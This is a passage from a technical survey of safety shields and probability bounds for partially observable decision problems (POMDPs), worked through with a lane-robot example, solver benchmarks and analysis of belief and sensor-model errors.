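The error grows quickly when the robot must pass several barriers and the free lane is drawn again, unseen, at each one. With n lanes and H barriers, the robot succeeds with probability n⁻ᴴ, which for three lanes and five barriers is 1/243, or about 0.4 per cent. The average of P* remains 1. QMDP gives 1/3, since it accounts for the first blind choice but assumes that the robot will see the free lane at the other four barriers. The expected losses on the five moves are 0.667, 0.222, 0.074, 0.025 and 0.008. They shrink because the robot is less likely to have survived to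 each later move.

The fast informed bound is exactly 1/243 in this problem, because knowing which lane was free at the previous barrier does not help at the next. But if the robot has to wait one move after each draw, this bound also rises to 1, because it is computed as if the robot learned the draw while waiting. The robot actually learns nothing while it waits, and its chance is still 1/243.

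Better sensors slow this decline but do not stop it. Suppose there are two lanes and 50 barriers, and a detector identifies the free lane correctly 99 per cent of the time. At the first barrier, the QMDP score for following the detector is 0.99, but the true probability of getting past all 50 barriers is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61.

### A limit on the ratio

With a single decision left, the average of P* is at most k times the true safety probability, where k is the number of possible states. The average is the sum of the k products b(s)P*(s), so the largest product is at least 1/k of the average. If the agent takes the best action for the state with the largest product, its probability of success is at least that product, even if the action fails in every other state. The problem with n lanes reaches this limit, since the average is 1 and the true probability is 1/n.

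The same argument works if we group all states that share a best action, so the factor is at most the number of different best actions. A car may have thousands of possible states, but if it can only brake or drive on, the factor is at most 2. An average of 0.97 then guarantees a true probability of at least 0.485, which is far too low for most safety requirements.

With several moves left, the limit no longer holds in general. At the start of the five-barrier example there are three possible states, and the average is 243 times the true safety probability. Even a robot that knew the first free lane would have to guess at the second barrier.

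The limit does hold over any number of moves if an agent that once knows the state can never lose track of it. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) studies problems of this kind. A POMDP is *posterior-deterministic* if the current state, the action and the next observation together determine the next state. The agent can again pick the state with the largest product, assume it is the true state, and work out each later state from its observations. If the assumption is correct, the agent knows the state throughout and succeeds with probability P*(s). Its overall chance of success is therefore at least 1/k of the average.

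The obstacle in the two-lane problem fits this definition because it does not move. The warehouse worker in the first section does not fit it, because he may enter or leave the aisle between readings and the detector is too noisy to determine whether he did.

### Lower bounds from executable policies

A factor of k is too coarse for a shield, but the weighted sum can also provide a much closer lower bound if the designer changes the table. The designer fixes several executable policies, computes P_π(s) for each, and takes the best average:

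max_π Σₛ b(s) P_π(s) ≤ V*(b)

This maximum covers only the policies on the designer's list. As the previous section showed, each sum is exact if the model and the belief are correct, so the maximum cannot be too high. Computing it at run time takes about as much work per policy as QMDP takes per action.

The simplest choice is a *blind policy*, which repeats one action whatever the sensors show. One sweep of the calculation for all the blind policies takes about as much computation as a sweep for QMDP. Ross and colleagues note that the resulting bound is usually not very tight. In the two-lane problem with a 50:50 belief, always passing left and always passing right each succeed with probability 0.5, and a robot that only waits or only looks never gets past the obstacle, so the bound is 0.5. Adding "look, then pass on the free side", a controller with three memory states, raises the bound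 to 0.95, the true value. Blind policies can do better if the task is only to avoid collisions, because staying stopped may be safe in most states.

Finding a good controller is hard, even though evaluating one is easy. Hauskrecht points out that finding the best policy that reacts only to the latest observation is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm for it is known. Assuming that the agent never sees anything, the opposite of QMDP's assumption, gives a lower bound, but computing the best blind sequence of actions is also NP-hard, whereas computing the table for full information takes only polynomial time.

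At each move, the agent can recompute the averages and switch to the policy that now has the highest one. Hauskrecht proves that an agent that does this is at least as successful as one that keeps its initial policy. He tested switching in his 20-room maze with six blind policies, one for each action. It controlled the robot better than a fixed policy did. As with QMDP, searching one step ahead was better still but slower.

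A shield can use the same idea to approve individual actions. Let Q_π(s,a) be the chance of success if the agent takes a in state s and follows π afterwards. The action is safe enough if the belief-weighted average of Q_π meets the requirement and the agent can switch to π on the next move.

### Closing the gap by search

A solver can raise the lower bound by combining stored policies into new ones. It picks a belief and, for each first action and each observation that could follow, selects the stored policy with the best average at the updated belief. Each action and its follow-up policies form a new executable policy, so the new policy's table gives a valid lower bound at every belief. If the solver has stored only "pass left" and "pass right" for the two-lane problem, one such update, or *backup*, at the 50:50 belief produces "look, then pass on the free side" and raises the bound from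 0.5 to 0.95.

For the upper bound, the solver stores values at selected beliefs and interpolates between them. This is sound because V* is convex, so its graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points. If the solver stores values only at beliefs that assign probability 1 to a single state, the interpolation is the belief-weighted average of P*. In the two-lane problem, once the solver has computed that a blind choice succeeds half the time, a backup at 50:50 lowers the upper bound there from 1 to 0.95. When the robot is 75 per cent sure which lane is blocked, interpolation gives 0.975, but the true value is 0.95. The solver would need to store values at more beliefs to remove the difference.

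Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI) chooses where to do the backups. It starts at the agent's current belief and follows the action with the highest upper bound. If that action is worse than it looks, the backups should eventually lower its bound until another action overtakes it. After each action, HSVI follows the observation that contributes most to the remaining gap between the bounds, based on the observation's probability and the gap at the belief it leads to. Once the gap is small enough, HSVI updates both bounds at every belief it visited, in reverse order.

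The original method requires a discount factor below 1. *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) treats reaching a target as earning a reward of 1, so that existing solvers, which can handle tens of thousands of states, can be used on safety problems. Ho and colleagues tested the effect of discounting by running SARSOP, a similar solver, on several benchmarks. In Grid-av 20, the best achievable probability lies between 0.782 and 0.783. SARSOP's supposed upper bounds were far below this. It returned an interval of 0.028 to 0.049 with a discount factor of 0.95, and 0.332 to 0.380 with 0.99.

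A discount factor of 0.99999 gave almost the right answer for the Grid-av 20 benchmark. For Refuel6, where the true value is 0.672, the same factor gave an interval of 0.20 to 0.98 because the search kept going through loops. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) proves that discounted rewards can approximate the probability of avoiding bad states as closely as desired, although they cannot represent it exactly. The Refuel6 result suggests that a close approximation may take a lot of computation when the objective is to reach a target.

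Ho and colleagues therefore built a version of HSVI without discounting. Loops can keep an upper bound too high. Suppose the agent can move back and forth between two beliefs and both have an upper bound of 1. A backup at either belief copies the 1 from the other, so neither bound falls, even if the agent can never reach the target from there. The algorithm periodically resets the upper bounds inside the explored region to their lower bounds and keeps the old upper bounds only at the region's edge. The recomputed values inside can then rise only as far as the values at the edge and the target allow. The algorithm also merges repeated beliefs, avoids repeating a loop within one search, and searches deeper when the bounds stop improving.

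At every stage, V* lies between the two bounds. The lower bound converges to V* if some optimal policy needs only finite memory, but in some problems the upper bound never converges to it. The table compares the algorithm with SAYNT, which produces only lower bounds, and with a breadth-first method that produces only upper bounds. Each run had a limit of two hours.

| Benchmark | Interval from Ho and colleagues | Time | SAYNT, lower bound | Breadth-first, upper bound |
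|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-av 4 | 0.928 to 0.928 | under 1 s | 0.928 | 0.984 |
| Grid-av 20 | 0.782 to 0.783 | 33 s | 0.667 | 1.0 |
| Refuel8 | 0.445 to 0.446 | 20 s | 0.445 | 0.509 |
| Drone 4-1 | 0.884 to 0.957 | 7,200 s | 0.890 | 0.942 |
| Refuel20 | 0.328 to 0.999 | 1,356 s | 0.204 | 0.999 |

On Grid-av 20, SAYNT took 1,986 seconds to reach its weaker lower bound. On Drone 4-1, the two one-sided methods together gave a narrower interval than the new algorithm.

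The solver's policy meets any safety requirement up to the lower bound. Requirements between the two bounds remain undecided, and for Refuel20 almost any requirement a designer might set falls in that range.

### Tighter upper bounds

A solver can save work by starting from a better upper bound. The tighter informed bound from the previous section assumes the agent sees the state two steps late. Krale and colleagues improve on this bound by using the convexity of V* differently.

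One method calculates upper values for the initial belief and for *one-step beliefs*, which are the beliefs an agent can have one move after it knew the state. Any later belief is a weighted mixture of these, and the same mixture of their upper values is an upper bound for it. Often more than one mixture is suitable, and the *optimised* version of the bound searches for the one that gives the lowest value.

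In the guessing problem, the belief after waiting is still 50:50. The tighter informed bound represents it as an equal mixture of two beliefs, 80:20 and 20:80, and assumes that the agent will learn which applies. The optimised version can use the initial 50:50 belief directly, so it scores waiting at 0.5γ, below the 0.5 for guessing. The agent then guesses immediately, as it should.

Finding the best mixture requires solving a linear program for each belief at every iteration, which usually takes too much computation. The paper also proposes an *entropy-based* version, which chooses one mixture per belief in advance and favours the most uncertain components. It gives the same correct answer in the guessing problem.

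Their tests on other problems use rewards with a discount factor of 0.95, so the results measure how tight the bounds are but cannot be read as safety probabilities. The table uses lower bounds from SARSOP as a stand-in for the true value.

| Problem | Lower bound | Fast informed bound | Tighter informed bound | Entropy-based version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 19.4 | 87.2 | 49.6 | 40.5 |
| Grid6x6 | 6.42 | 8.31 | 8.15 | 7.25 |
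| Hallway2 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| RockSample (5,3) | 16.9 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 18.3 |

In Tiger, the agent has to work out which of two doors hides a tiger before it opens one. The entropy-based version cuts the fast informed bound by more than half, but the result is still about twice the true value. In RockSample, it does not improve the bound. Krale and colleagues explain that the gain is small when all the uncertainty is about the initial state, as it is for the lane robot and its stationary obstacle. The extra computation can also be considerable. For Hallway2, the three bounds took 5, 52 and 777 seconds to compute.

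The tighter informed bound often helped the solver despite this drawback. On a small maintenance problem, it cut SARSOP's running time from 616 seconds to 106. SARSOP could not finish any of nine larger problems within an hour, but on eight of them the gap remaining after an hour was smaller when it started from the tighter informed bound than from the fast informed bound. In the hardest case, the gap fell only from 1.56 to 1.35 times the lower bound.

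A tighter bound does not always lead to better decisions, as Hauskrecht found in 2000 using a maze problem. He measured each bound by its mean over 2,000 random beliefs and each controller by its mean reward over 2,000 simulated 60-step runs. The fast informed bound is tighter than QMDP and also gave better control on average, though he warned that no theory guaranteed this. Interpolating between carefully chosen beliefs tightened the upper bound greatly as he added points, but the resulting controllers performed worse than those based on QMDP. He attributed this to the shape of the interpolated function, since a controller depends mostly on the relative sizes of the values.

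Hauskrecht also proved results that favour basing a controller on the lower bound. Suppose the two bounds differ by at most ε at every belief. A controller that looks one step ahead using either bound then falls short of the best possible value by at most ε(2 − γ)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.95 this is 21ε, so a gap of 0.01 between the bounds would allow a shortfall of 0.21. But if the solver builds up its lower bound from an executable policy, one backup at a time, a controller based on that bound never does worse than the bound itself, so its shortfall is at most ε.

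### What algorithms can and cannot compute

Computing V* is PSPACE-complete for a fixed number of moves and undecidable without a deadline, when even a rough approximation may be impossible. Fijalkow and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm can determine, for every POMDP, whether the best probability of eventually reaching a target is above 2/3 or below 1/3. No solver can therefore guarantee to close a wide interval in every problem, however long it runs. An algorithm can decide whether some policy reaches the target with probability exactly 1, but this does not help with a requirement such as 0.95.

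Avoiding bad states forever is an easier objective, and Fijalkow and colleagues report that its value can be approximated in every POMDP. The chance of having avoided every bad state can only fall as the number of moves increases, so calculating it over 20 moves gives an upper bound on the chance of staying safe forever. A 20-move calculation gives a lower bound on the chance of ever reaching a target, because additional moves can only raise that chance.

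Their main theorem is that an algorithm can approximate the highest probability of reaching a target to any precision in a posterior-deterministic POMDP. These POMDPs include any problem in which the agent sees everything except one fact that never changes, such as whether a machine has a permanent fault. The algorithm searches forward through the possible beliefs and keeps a lower and an upper bound on that probability.

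The algorithm has to handle cases where the agent could act forever without reaching the target. In some of these cases, the agent's readings over time let it distinguish groups of possible states with as much confidence as it likes. In the others, only finitely many beliefs can occur, so the algorithm can examine them all. Fijalkow and colleagues use this distinction to prove that the two bounds always converge.

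Another manageable class is *revealing* POMDPs, in which each move has some chance of showing the agent the exact state. For example, a sensor might sometimes report nothing but always be right when it does report. *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) defines the approximation problem as finding a number within ε of the best success probability. Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie (2026), in *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs*, report that this problem can be solved in exponential time for revealing POMDPs. They prove that approximating the long-run average reward in the same class is EXPTIME-complete, even for any fixed error below 1/2, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm.

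The average of P* can overstate safety even when the sensor sometimes gives perfect readings. Suppose the robot at the five barriers has a sensor that reveals the free lane 90 per cent of the time and otherwise reports nothing. The robot gets past each barrier with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.933. Its probability of getting past all five is therefore about 0.71, while the average of P* is still 1.

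## Taking the minimum over the possible states

A cautious designer may drop the weights and judge an action by the worst of the possible states. At least three calculations do this, but only one gives a lower bound on the true safety probability V*(b). The other two can overstate safety as badly as the averages do, because they take the minimum of numbers calculated as if the agent could see the state.

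### Three minimum rules and the lane robot

The rules give different results on the two-lane problem, where V* at a 50:50 belief is 0.95. Each minimum in the table is taken over the two possible states.

| Rule | Formula | Value | First move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest P* | minₛ P*(s) | 1 | none given |
| Worst-case Q* | maxₐ minₛ Q*(s,a) | 1 | Wait |
| Common-policy minimum | max_π minₛ P_π(s) | 0.95 | Look |

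A minimum never exceeds the average of the same numbers. Here the two are equal because P* is 1 in both states. This happens whenever the danger is in a different place in each state but equally great.

Like QMDP, the worst-case Q* rule mistakenly selects waiting, giving it a score of 1 although the robot's chance of success is then 0.50. The error can also be as large as it was for the averages. If the robot facing five barriers with three lanes each must first wait one move, the smallest P* and the worst-case Q* are both 1, but its true chance of success is 1/243.

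The common-policy minimum is the lowest success probability that one fixed executable policy has across the possible states. "Pass left" succeeds with probability 1 in one state and 0 in the other, so its minimum is 0. "Look, then pass on the free side" succeeds with probability 0.95 in both, so its minimum is 0.95, which in this case equals V*.

To prove that this rule always gives a lower bound, take any executable policy π and let m be the smallest P_π(s) among the possible states. Then

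V*(b) ≥ Σₛ b(s) P_π(s) ≥ Σₛ b(s) m = m

The left inequality holds because V* is the best value that any executable policy achieves, and the right one holds because no P_π(s) is below m. The argument works for every π, including the one with the highest minimum. Since m does not depend on the weights, the bound holds for every belief over those states. The other two rules can exceed V*, as in the lane robot example, where both return 1 and V* is 0.95.

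Like QMDP, the worst-case Q* is sound when the action is the last decision, because Q*(s,a) then equals P_π(s). For example, on the lane robot's last move, passing left has a worst case of 0, which is a valid but useless lower bound on its true value of 0.50. The rule is also sound for looking, because looking reveals the free lane before the next choice.

Randomising can raise the minimum. If the lane robot could not look, every fixed choice of lane would have a worst case of 0, but a coin flip would succeed with probability 0.5 whichever lane was blocked. The minimax theorem implies that the highest minimum a randomised policy can achieve equals the lowest value of V* over all beliefs on the possible states, which here is also 0.5. Randomising brings no gain when the agent knows its belief and maximises the average, because the better lane is always at least as good as a coin flip.

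### A guarantee that the agent can throw away

Suppose a detector correctly identifies the blocked lane 97 per cent of the time while the lane robot waits. The policy "wait, then take the lane the detector shows as free" succeeds with probability 0.97 in either state. The common-policy minimum is therefore 0.97, and waiting is better for the robot than looking.

After the reading, both lanes are still possible because the detector may be wrong. If the robot recalculates the minimum, it gets a worst case of 0 for passing on either side and 0.5 for a coin flip. So it flips a coin, and its chance of success drops from 0.97 to 0.50.

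The robot keeps its 0.97 if it follows the original policy to the end. It can also reconsider by comparing belief-weighted averages of P_π, since Hauskrecht proved that switching policies on that basis never makes the agent less successful. Switching based on the minimum has no such guarantee, because the minimum ignores how much more likely the reading has made one lane than the other.

### Support-based shields

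The difficulty disappears when the policy must be certain to succeed. A belief-weighted average of P_π(s) equals 1 only if P_π(s) is 1 in every possible state, so the average is 1 exactly when the minimum is 1. A policy that is certain to succeed at the start also remains certain to succeed after every reading that can occur. Support-based shields rely on both facts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* combines such a shield with deep reinforcement learning, based on theory from *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020).

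The shield tracks the set B of possible states instead of a belief. After action a and observation o, the new set is

B′ = {s′ : Z(o|s′) > 0, and T(s,a,s′) > 0 for some s in B}

This update depends only on which entries of T and Z are zero. The designer then builds a graph with one node for each set that can arise. An action leads from B to every B′ that some observation could produce. A set is bad if it contains any bad state, and is a goal only if all its states are goals.

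An offline calculation finds the *winning* sets, from which some executable policy reaches the goal with probability 1 and a bad state with probability 0. If the agent only has to avoid bad states, the calculation deletes the bad sets, then deletes every set from which every action might lead to a deleted set, and repeats the second step until no more sets are deleted. If the agent must also reach a goal, it also deletes sets with no remaining path to one. At run time, the shield allows an action only if every set that could follow is winning.

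The verdict depends only on the graph, so knowing what is possible is enough. The probability of entering a bad state is zero exactly when no possible path leads to one. If the agent always has some path to the goal, each attempt to reach it succeeds with at least some fixed probability because the graph is finite, so the chance that every attempt fails shrinks to zero.

For example, the lane robot might have unlimited time and a risk-free sensor that shows the obstacle only 30 per cent of the time and otherwise reports nothing. After 20 attempts, the chance that the robot still does not know which lane is free is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. If the sensor worked 1 per cent of the time, the robot would need more attempts, but the verdict would be the same. Junges and colleagues distinguish this "almost-sure" success from sure success, because an endless run of failures remains possible but has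 probability zero. The guarantee therefore puts no limit on how long the task takes.

A shield cannot make an agent move toward the goal, so *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* adds a fairness condition that requires the agent to keep trying every allowed action in any situation that keeps recurring. An agent that chooses at random among the allowed actions meets this condition, and *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2014) proves that an agent choosing uniformly at random reaches the goal with probability 1.

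The model's graph must still include every transition that can happen, because a missing one can make the shield unsafe. If the agent only has to avoid bad states, the graph may also include transitions that never happen, which at worst makes the shield too strict. If the agent must also reach a goal, the graph must be exact, because an imaginary transition might be the only path to the goal.

### How to compute the winning sets

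A problem with n states can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 sets of possible states, which is more than a million for Hauskrecht's 20-room maze. In *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs*, Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies (2015) note that almost-sure reachability is EXPTIME-complete, but that policies with little memory suffice in many practical cases. So they encode the search for such a policy as a logical formula and pass it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true.

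Junges and colleagues build up the winning sets from many such searches, using two facts. Every subset of a winning set is winning, because ruling out a state cannot hurt the agent, so the program needs to store only the largest sets. The union of two winning sets is winning if the same policy wins from both. In the lane robot example, "obstacle left" and "obstacle right" are each winning, but no single policy wins from both, so the set that contains both is not winning.

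In the paper's maze example, three corridor cells look alike to the agent, and the goal lies south of the middle one. An agent that may be in either outer cell has to go north first, but a policy that reacts only to the latest reading would then also go north in the middle cell and never reach the goal. The solver first finds a simple policy that wins from the cells at the top of the outer corridors. It then treats reaching those cells as reaching the goal, which makes "go north, then follow the known policy" easy to find.

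The search stops when the solver can add no more sets. It may miss some winning sets, so the shield may block safe actions, but it never allows an unsafe one. Junges and colleagues report that the method handles problems with billions of sets.

### Why the lane robot gets stuck

In the two-lane problem, missing the deadline counts as failure, so the state has to include the number of moves left. From the set that contains both lanes, passing on either side might cause a collision, and so might looking. Waiting leads to the same two lanes with one move left, when every choice might fail. The set therefore has no winning policy, so the shield blocks all four moves. It would block them even if the risk from looking were one in a million. If the robot only had to avoid collisions, the shield would let it wait forever but block every other move.

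The cause is the requirement of certainty, not the minimum, since no policy in this problem is certain to succeed. Many systems cannot meet that requirement. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* that many agents, including their taxiing aircraft, will violate safety with probability 1 if they run for an unlimited time.

A designer cannot simply replace certainty with a required safety probability of 0.97, because the set of possible states would no longer determine whether the requirement can be met. For example, given the same two possible states, a robot that is 98 per cent sure the lane is free meets the requirement by passing at once, but a robot with a 50:50 belief cannot meet it.

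### Online planning and compositional shields

*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) adds a support-based shield to POMCP, a planner that chooses each action by simulating many runs from the current belief. POMCP represents the belief by a sample of states, called particles. In the paper's example, a robot on a slippery grid moves one cell with probability 0.8 and two with probability 0.2. It may be in the second or third cell of the top row, and there is an obstacle in the fifth. Moving east from the third cell could take it to the obstacle, so the shield removes that action.

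*Prior pruning* makes this check once, for the actions available now. *On-the-fly backtracking* repeats it for every action inside the simulations, so that the planner does not evaluate an action using simulated runs that the shield would have stopped. Sheng and colleagues found that on-the-fly backtracking generally earned more reward.

The sample can leave out a possible state. Sheng and colleagues drew 10,000 particles from the initial distribution. If the draws are independent, a sample of that size omits a state with belief 0.0001 about 37 per cent of the time. They mention this risk for prior pruning and say that a sufficiently large sample can offer safety guarantees. On-the-fly backtracking uses the same kind of sample, so I expect it to have the same weakness, although they describe its policy as safe without repeating the warning.

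For large problems, the method divides the model into rooms and computes the winning sets room by room, starting with the room that contains the goal. The winning sets of a finished room then serve as goals for its neighbours. This worked on a rock-sampling problem with 1.2 million states, where a single calculation for the whole model did not finish within its one-hour limit. However, the method misses some winning sets, for example where the only safe route leads back through the previous room.

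In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) also compute one shield per part, but they allow only the actions that every shield allows. On a grid with 257 states, this took 1,504 seconds, compared with 6,314 for a single shield. On a grid with 401 states, it took 1,605 seconds, while the single shield computation timed out. They prove that if the parts cover the whole model, the combined shield never lets the agent enter a bad state.

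That theorem does not rule out getting stuck. Suppose a designer splits the two-lane problem into a part for "obstacle left" and a part for "obstacle right", gives each part only its own possible states, and counts a missed deadline as a bad state. The shield for "obstacle left" allows waiting because the robot can pass on the right afterwards, and the shield for "obstacle right" allows it because the robot can pass on the left. But once the robot has waited, no action satisfies both shields. Each shield is computed as if the robot could follow that part's own policy later, which is the error in the worst-case Q* rule. A single shield would have shown at the outset that no safe action follows waiting. If the robot could also have turned back on its first move, a single shield would have allowed only that, while the combined shield would have allowed waiting as well.

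### Conformal shields

Scarbro and colleagues take the set of possible states from a neural network instead of from the history. They use *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns a classifier's single guess into a set of labels. For a new image o with true state s, the set C(o) satisfies

Pr(s ∈ C(o)) ≥ 1 − α

where the designer chooses α. In the usual method, the designer takes labelled images that the network did not see in training and scores how badly the network's output fits each true label. The set for a new image then contains every label whose score is below a cut-off. With 825 calibration images, the number in their case study, and α = 0.05, the cut-off is the 785th-lowest score. If the new image is like the others, its true label is equally likely to take any of the 826 ranks, so the set contains it with probability at least 785/826, or just over 0.95.

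"Like the others" means that the new example is *exchangeable* with the calibration examples, so every ordering of them all is equally likely. A moving agent can easily break this assumption. Scarbro and colleagues describe calibrating on data from an agent that has no shield and picks its actions at random. Once a shield controls the actions, the agent visits different positions, so the images change too.

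The coverage is also an average over images. If 96 per cent of the calibration images come from near the centre line and the sets always contain the true position there, overall coverage is at least 0.96 even if the sets miss the true position in every image near the edge. An aircraft would then have no protection near the edge, where it needs it most.

The shield allows an action only if it is admissible in every member of C(o). Scarbro and colleagues call an action admissible if its risk in that state is at most λ, and they calculate this risk with the best later actions of an agent that sees the true state. If the aim is to stay out of unsafe states, the test is

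min Q*(s,a) ≥ 1 − λ, over all s in C(o)

This is the worst-case Q* rule with a cut-off. Suppose the network's set contains both lanes and λ is 0.10. The shield allows the lane robot to wait or look. One version of their agent picks the allowed action with the smallest worst-case risk, so the robot would wait. If the next image leaves both lanes in the set, neither lane passes the test, and the robot is stuck. Being stuck is better than a collision if the robot can safely stay where it is.

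Scarbro and colleagues do not prove that the shield makes the agent safe. They want to guarantee that an allowed action has a risk of at most λ with probability at least 1 − α. The proof would be straightforward if the calibration images came from the same distribution as the images the shielded agent sees. They suggest bringing the two distributions closer by repeatedly running the shielded agent, collecting new images and recalibrating, but leave that to future work, along with any guarantee for a whole run with imperfect perception. They also say the intended guarantee assumes perfect perception after the current action, which they call a best-case scenario. So even a proof would not cover the lane robot, because its trouble begins after it waits.

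The set C(o) depends only on the current image, so it may include the edge even if the previous image placed the aircraft on the centre line and the aircraft cannot reach the edge in one step. A support-based shield would have ruled that position out.

### Ignoring the least likely states

A designer can combine the two approaches by dropping states that are very unlikely and taking the minimum over the rest. Let G be the states that remain, and let the dropped states have total belief ε. For any executable policy π,

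V_π(b) ≥ Σ b(s) P_π(s), summed over G, ≥ (1 − ε) · min P_π(s), taken over G

The left inequality comes from assuming that π always fails in the dropped states, and the right one from replacing each remaining value with the smallest. Taking the best π therefore shows that V*(b) is at least (1 − ε) times the common-policy minimum over G.

When the lane robot is 98 per cent sure that the obstacle is on the left, it can get a bound of 0.98 by dropping the other state and passing on the right. If it keeps both states, looking gives a bound of 0.95. When it is 90 per cent sure, dropping the unlikely state gives 0.90, so keeping both is better. To meet an overall requirement of 0.95 with ε = 0.02, the policy π must succeed with probability at least 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97, in every remaining state. The factor 1 − ε applies once, however many moves follow, provided the agent carries out π to the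 end.

The same bound lets us derive a minimum chance of success from the admissibility average, which is not usually possible. Suppose an action is admissible in a state only if taking it and then following a fixed executable policy π succeeds with probability at least 0.90. If the agent is 95 per cent sure that the action is admissible, its chance of success with this plan is at least 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. The calculation fails if the test uses Q* instead, because waiting would then pass in both lane states.

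If the designer trusts every b(s), the full average of P_π(s) is at least as high as this bound and takes no more computation. Dropping states is useful when the designer trusts only the total, for example because tests show that a tracker's set contains the true state 98 per cent of the time. The bound holds at a particular moment only if that figure is right for the current history. A conformal set does not ensure this, because its coverage is an average over many images.

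### What the minimum gives up

The main objection to minimum rules is that they treat a barely possible state like a likely one. Scarbro and Mangal write that reasoning from the set alone discards the distinction between a state with probability 0.49 and one with probability 10⁻⁴. If the lane robot is 99.99 per cent sure which lane is free, it should pass at once, with a 0.01 per cent risk of collision. The common-policy minimum makes it look instead, which raises the risk to 5 per cent.

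With noisy sensors, unlikely states often stay in the set of possible states, because a state is removed only when the readings would be impossible in it. For example, a detector might fire with probability 0.85 if a parked vehicle is ahead and 0.15 if not. Starting from a 50:50 belief, ten readings without a signal reduce the belief in a vehicle to about 3 in 100 million, if the errors are independent, but the set of possible states does not change.

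But the small belief may be wrong. If low sun blinds the detector and every frame repeats the same error, ten readings contain no more information than one, and the correct belief is 0.15, about five million times higher. The minimum stays the same because it does not depend on the belief.

This reply is strongest for support-based shields, which use no probabilities. The common-policy minimum does not use the current belief, but each P_π(s) still depends on T and on how the sensors will behave later. The lane robot's 0.95, for example, is only as reliable as the estimate that looking causes a collision 5 per cent of the time. A designer who trusts the sensor model within limits can instead take the minimum over a set of beliefs, which keeps some of the information that a set of states leaves out.

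Even a support-based shield depends on the zeros in its model being correct. A label that never appeared in the test images for some position may still appear there in use, and the shield will then wrongly rule that position out. Treating all such labels as possible removes this danger, but then readings rule out fewer states and the sets of possible states grow. In Scarbro and Mangal's aircraft benchmark, the sets were already so large with the estimated model that the support-based shield had no winning set and blocked almost every run from the first step.

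## Uncertain sensor models and the worst case over a set of beliefs

An average of state success probabilities can be wrong even if every state's probability is right, because the weights may be wrong. The weights are the agent's belief, which it computes from an estimated sensor model, often with an approximate filter. Minimum rules avoid this problem because they ignore the weights, but this also makes them very cautious. A designer who knows roughly how accurate the sensors are can instead find all the beliefs that fit the history and use the lowest average among them.

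### How far a wrong belief moves the average

Let b be the correct belief and b̂ the belief that the agent computes. Let f(s) be any per-state number between 0 and 1, such as P_π(s), Q*(s,a) or an admissibility verdict. Then

|Σₛ b̂(s) f(s) − Σₛ b(s) f(s)| ≤ D, where D = ½ Σₛ |b̂(s) − b(s)|

D is the total variation distance, the amount of probability that would have to move between states to turn one belief into the other. The bound holds because the excess probability that b̂ gives to some states adds up to D, and since f is at most 1, this excess raises the average by at most D. The other states have too little probability, which can only lower the average or leave it unchanged. The average is therefore too high by at most D, and the same argument with the two beliefs swapped shows that it is too low by at most D.

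If every f(s) lies between m and M, the limit shrinks to (M − m)D. For example, if an action succeeds with probability between 0.90 and 0.99 in every possible state and D is 0.2, the average success probability is off by at most 0.018. With an admissibility cut-off of 0.95, the same belief error could change the admissibility average by as much as 0.2, because the verdict switches from 0 to 1 at the cut-off.

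The bound covers only the weights. A wrong sensor model also distorts P_π(s), which depends on how the sensors will behave on later moves. The error leaves P* and Q* unchanged because their formulas contain no Z.

### Three readings or one

Suppose a sensor reports "clear" with probability 0.9 when the path is clear and 0.2 when it is blocked. The agent starts with a belief of 0.5 that the path is clear and receives three "clear" readings. If the errors are independent, its belief should rise to 0.9³ ÷ (0.9³ + 0.2³) = 0.989. But if the same glare affects all three frames, the later readings may be copies of the first and add no information. In that case, the correct belief is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.818.

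An agent that mistakes copied readings for independent ones has a belief error of 0.171. If driving on is admissible only when the path is clear, the agent's admissibility average is too high by the same amount, and the action passes a threshold of 0.95. The probability that the path is blocked is 18 per cent, about 17 times the 1.1 per cent the agent calculates.

Occasional copying also leads an agent that assumes independent errors to underestimate the risk. If the sensor repeats its first reading throughout a run with probability 0.1 and makes independent errors otherwise, the path is blocked with probability 3.5 per cent after three "clear" readings and 4.7 per cent after ten. An agent that assumes independence calculates 3 in 10 million after ten. The actual risk rises slightly because a longer run of identical readings makes it more likely that the sensor is repeating itself.

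As with simulation tests, the remedy is to include the cause of the repeated error in the state. Bayes' rule then gives repeated readings less weight, but each yes-or-no fact added, such as "glare", doubles the number of states, and the designer has to anticipate it.

### Few samples, changed conditions and approximate filters

Limited data can also make a sensor table wrong. If a network correctly labels all 50 test images of a state, its observed error rate is 0, but a network with a true error rate of 2 per cent would also label all 50 correctly more than a third of the time.

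The sensor may also change after testing. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) name calibration drift and sensor degradation as causes in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*. One of their examples is ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose policy comes from QMDP and an approximate sensor model. They argue that engineers must check such a policy against a range of sensor models before deployment.

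The filter that computes the belief may also introduce errors. Suppose it drops a state with probability 0.001 to save computation, which makes D 0.001. If the next reading is 999 times as likely in that state as in the others, the state's correct probability rises to 0.5 while the filter keeps it at 0, so D rises to 0.5. The bound on the average still holds, but a small D at one step does not guarantee a small D at the next.

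Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021) give a more extreme example in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*. Their filter removes a state whose probability is 0.25, but the next reading can occur only if the system was in that state. The filter therefore assigns probability zero to a reading it has just received. They conclude that pruning small probabilities can cause an error of any size in the estimated risk.

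### Sensor intervals from labelled data

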